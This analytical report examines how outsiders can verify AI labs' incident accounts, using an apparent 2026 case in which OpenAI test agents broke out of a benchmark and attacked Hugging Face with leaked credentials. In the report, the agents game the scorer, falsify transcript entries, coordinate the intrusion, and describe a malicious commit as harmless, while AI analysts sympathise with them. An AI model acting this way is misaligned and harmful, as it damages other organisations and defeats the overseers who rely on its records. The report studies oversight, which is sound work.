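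Hugging Face might also have been warned before the breach began on 11 July. If the June alert had led responders to look for earlier cases of internet access, they could have found that agents had used six leaked Hugging Face credentials in May, and told the company. Hugging Face could then have searched its public datasets for other exposed credentials. The July attack began with 14 credentials that an agent found in one of those datasets.

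Other labs would have heard three weeks earlier. If Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it did in July, it would have found its first three incidents in early July, and the organisations could have replaced their credentials sooner. The public notice, due on 12 July, would have come a day after the intrusion started, too late to prevent the breach. But it would have given Hugging Face's investigators a likely suspect four days before they published their own notice, which did not identify one.

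None of this is certain. The leaders might have read the notice and agreed with the on-call staff that the run could continue. They might also have restarted the tests, because the repair could have looked sound. On 6 July the rebuilt package service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, and nobody yet knew about the flaw that agents would use two days later. Hugging Face might not have found the 14 credentials, and even if it had, the agents might have found others.

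The published evidence is not enough to establish why the on-call staff let the run continue. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, but the period OpenAI defined for their review began on 7 July, ten days after that decision.

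## Who can check that a report is true?

Almost all the evidence of what OpenAI's agents did inside the company comes from OpenAI's own records. Hugging Face had logs of the break-in, so it could check that part of OpenAI's account. Outsiders had no records of the June takeover of the package service, and they can't tell whether OpenAI's account of its missed alerts is complete.

A lab's account can mislead even if every statement in it is true, because the lab chooses which period to examine, which transcripts to read and which questions to ask. The lab also has a stake in the conclusion. Readers had nothing to check Anthropic's July explanation against, and that explanation, since withdrawn, made its models look better than the September one did.

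The records may be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. By 19 July, agents probably also had enough control over the system that held their messages to delete some, and OpenAI did not copy those messages until the next day. It had already wiped an earlier set when it replaced the package service on 6 July. A lab should copy the evidence before it repairs the system. In October, METR urged companies to protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security infrastructure, according to its *Updates* page.

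### The METR and Redwood investigation

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They started that evening and spent two days at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more mid-month. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for their analysis.

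They agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the ExploitGym test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a broader pattern. It also excluded questions that required judging OpenAI, such as whether its safeguards worked, how well it had investigated and whether its planned fixes would help.

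OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July. It said that agents first gained administrator access to the package service on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. But the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and nearly everything else dated from 7 July or later. A shorter summary by Greenblatt gives the period in scope as 7–13 July. By the full report's dates, the 27 June decision to let a suspicious run continue fell within the period but outside the seven questions.

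The investigators got much of their data late. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts picked this way can show how the attack worked, but not how typical the attackers were of the agents on the message board. On the third visit, 11 days before publication, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. The two sets overlapped, and together they held about 1,300 different transcripts. The investigators also had a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

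The extra data led them to revise their report considerably. Until the third visit, for example, they had thought "PHASEONE", a term the agents used on the board, was a stage in a project. It was usually the name of an agent that organised the work of hundreds of others.

To check whether the data was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. If agents missing from the data had written 5% of the messages, the chance of drawing at least one of theirs would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The investigators concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although most transcripts lacked small parts. Other reviewers should use this test rather than rely on a lab's assurance that it has handed everything over, but the test can't detect messages missing from the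 copy of the board itself.

### What the investigators found

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to fool the scorer, and the most important finding is that they didn't need to. Within about four hours, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flags.

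Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the others on the board. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, and in those cases the agents wanted to fool the scorer rather than people.

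The investigators also found that the attack had weakened considerably before Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including most of the main coordinators, stopped at once. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that something outside the agents' control ended the runs, so it is unclear how much further the attack would otherwise have gone.

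Their report partly makes up for OpenAI's failure to publish its prompt by paraphrasing it. According to the paraphrase, the prompt told each agent to use one specific flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Readers still can't check the exact wording.

### Limits of the investigation

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so AI agents did most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data and reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

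In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. A model from another developer would be an obvious cross-check, if the lab allowed it to read the transcripts.

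The investigators could not run the research prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Restricting access to a dangerous model is a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the kind of replay that led Anthropic to withdraw its explanation. The findings about motive therefore depend mainly on what the agents wrote, as Anthropic's July account did.

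OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It removed some quantities and some context on how it had trained and used the prototype. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report to OpenAI had more than 100. At the top of the public version, the investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the text. That statement is useful because it helps readers find the gaps.

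OpenAI influenced the text by commenting on the draft as well as through redaction. In response to the comments, the investigators made corrections and also changed the draft's emphasis and tone. They admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, although they stand by their conclusions. They are unusually frank about the main weakness of any review by invitation, which is that reviewers depend on being invited again even if they refuse a fee.

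OpenAI and METR already had a precedent for looser terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) credits Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with allowing more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had.

Critics focused on the terms of the investigation. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, said in a remark reported by Fortune that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter to OpenAI of "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access.

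OpenAI has a reasonable defence. No law required it to give outside investigators access, and it did so while its own investigation was still under way. It twice extended the visits when the investigators pointed out gaps, gave them transcripts it attested were unredacted, and let them question nine of its researchers in some depth. The investigators called the exercise "an excellent precedent". Cotra also felt free to call the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

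The late data is hard to reconcile with an attempt to hide what the agents did. But the investigation was not a check on OpenAI's own conduct or its technical report. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and the agreement did not cover confirming its claims. Because both documents came out on the same day, a reader could easily assume that the investigators had confirmed OpenAI's report.

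### METR's proposals and its agreement with Anthropic

METR published its ideas about such investigations on 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least thoroughly reviewing the work.

Some of METR's questions are about the behaviour itself: which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The rest are about causes, such as whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes.

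To answer questions about an incident, outsiders would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the test environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested retraining a model without certain data to see whether its behaviour changed. This work could take weeks or months, so METR proposed publishing basic facts from narrower investigations first.

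The OpenAI investigation was one of these narrower ones. Six of its seven questions closely matched METR's list, but it left out nearly everything about causes. That is a sensible first stage if a second follows. OpenAI has since given outsiders more time on a related subject. In October, METR announced on its *Updates* page that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and had found several new weaknesses.

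In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had actually observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

Anthropic offered METR better terms than OpenAI had. In its September assessment, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents independently. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it should be able to look for earlier signs of the same behaviour, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do. Anthropic's staff may also share confidential information with METR.

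The results are not yet public. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on 4 November. On 23 November, METR still listed no report on Anthropic's incidents, although it had published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report in the meantime. An extension would be a good reason for the delay, but a short public notice would help readers tell an extended investigation from a stalled one. METR had not listed a review of the AISI incident either. Anthropic planned to do its own assessment of Claude's behaviour in that incident.

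Unlike METR, the security company CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. A firm in that position may see more than METR did and know more about computer intrusions, but it works for the lab and reports to it, and the lawyers may be able to keep its findings confidential. Its work can make a lab's report more accurate, but it isn't an independent check.

### What Congress asked for

Casar had led a letter asking OpenAI for its logs on 10 August. OpenAI replied on 31 August without them, pointing to its Black Hat talk, its blog post, the METR and Redwood investigation, and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog. Casar called this insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September. According to his second letter, OpenAI had not told him:

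- how many times its models had got onto the internet without authorisation
- whether staff had disconnected monitoring during earlier tests, as press reports claimed
- what risk level it had assigned to the models before the tests
- whether it had given information about the incident to law enforcement
- what had happened to the credentials and data that the agents took

Most of these questions have short answers that would not help an attacker. Casar's request that OpenAI publicly release the logs is harder to grant in full, because they contain attack methods and probably other people's data. OpenAI could have offered to show the logs confidentially to congressional staff with technical help.

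Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, after the agents' posts on the German wiki were discovered. He asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested, why it had limited the period, and whether it had given them data about the wiki. He also asked when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches. He gave OpenAI until 24 September to reply.

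Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee that heard Painter, opened an inquiry the same week. He demanded answers from OpenAI, along with records of its policies and its handling of rogue agents (The Next Web, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). In his letter, which Axios obtained (*Scoop*, 2026), he complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report. Hawley said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to the hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

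A company can answer a letter from a member of Congress as fully or as briefly as it likes. A committee can issue a subpoena, but it also needs people who can interpret what it receives. Casar wrote that agents had tried to alter their logs "to avoid detection", but the investigators found that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer. Blumenthal described agents planning to sacrifice themselves as decoys, but in the investigators' account, agents gave up their own tasks to gather information about the scorer.

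A court might also obtain evidence. Liu reports that on 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could ask the court to make OpenAI hand over documents, but this would probably take a long time, and a judge could keep the most sensitive ones sealed.

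### Comparing the possible verifiers

California has created a new type of outside reviewer. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk. These organizations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result, and they must reach their conclusions free from the company's control.

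SB 813 would do little to help anyone check an incident report, because it neither requires companies to hire a verifier nor gives verifiers the right to see a company's logs. An earlier version would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law does have a useful rule for the annual reports that verifiers must submit about their own methods and funding. A verifier that redacts its report must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Labs could adopt the same rule for outside reviews of incidents.

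| Verifier | Access | Independence | Skill | Speed | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited non-profit | Whatever the lab allows | No fee, but needs future invitations | High on agents' behaviour | Days for a narrow review, months for a full one | Good if the data stays on site |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the lab is a major client | Strong on controls, less tested on agents | Set by the contract | Set by the contract |
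| Verifier under SB 813 | Whatever the lab allows | Fee can't depend on the result | The state checks it | Not yet tested | The state can weigh security lapses when deciding whether to end a designation |
| Public investigator | Can compel evidence | Strong towards the lab, exposed to politics | Would need specialists | Probably months | More people handle the data |

These ratings are judgements, and only the first row is supported by much evidence from AI incidents. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire paid auditors by 31 December, so auditors will soon have a larger role. An auditor can check whether a lab followed its own procedures, such as pausing a run within 30 minutes of a severe alert, but is less suited to working out why 700 agents joined an attack. California also passed a companion law, AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards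 for their independence, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

Sharing sensitive material with any outsider creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to publicly available models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A group that holds several labs' secrets is an attractive target, so it makes sense to keep the most sensitive transcripts on each lab's premises. But reviewers then lose access when they leave, and may notice a gap too late to fill it.

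Only a public investigator could examine what a lab would rather leave out. Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the July breach, and that everyone known to have examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They propose a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, also wants the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation.

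The main objections are that such a body would be slow, would struggle to hire people whom labs pay far more, and might not last, since the administration emptied the Cyber Safety Review Board during an investigation. Using outside specialists would help with hiring, and a statute would help the body last. Speed matters less if an invited review comes first, since METR and Redwood published within a month of starting.

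An invited group and a public investigator would work best together. The group could study the agents' behaviour in every serious case, and the investigator could take over when an agent has broken into another organisation or the lab refuses important access. OpenAI was able to exclude its own decisions from the July review because the alternative was no outside review at all. A lab would have less to gain from a narrow agreement if it knew an investigator could demand the records anyway, even when the investigator did not use that power.

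All of these reviewers may find the evidence harder to read in future. Blumenthal's letter cites OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was "less monitorable" than earlier models. It also cites safety researchers' warnings that changes to how the model reasons could hamper investigations like this one. The METR and Redwood findings depended on reasoning that the agents wrote in more or less ordinary English. If later models reason more in a form that people can't read, reviewers will have to rely more on the agents' actions and on replays that require access to the model.

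### What to disclose about an outside review

"Independent experts reviewed our findings" could describe a week of reading selected transcripts or a year of unrestricted access. A lab that relies on an outside review should therefore state:

- who the reviewers were, who chose them, and what money or free services they received
- which questions they answered, which the agreement excluded, and at whose request
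- what dates they covered, who set those dates, and why
- what evidence they saw, who selected it, when it arrived, and how they tested whether it was complete
- whether they could run the models involved and interview staff
- how much of the analysis AI did, and which models did it
- who could remove or change text, what they removed, and whether the reviewers thought it important
- whether the reviewers had read the lab's own report and agreed with it

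The METR and Redwood report covers nearly all of this, which is one reason its critics could be so specific. The lab should also mark which of the eleven fields in its own report the reviewers checked. In OpenAI's case, the reviewers examined the agents' actions and reasoning, the models, the instructions and part of the timeline, but not OpenAI's search for other incidents, its dealings with affected parties or its fixes.
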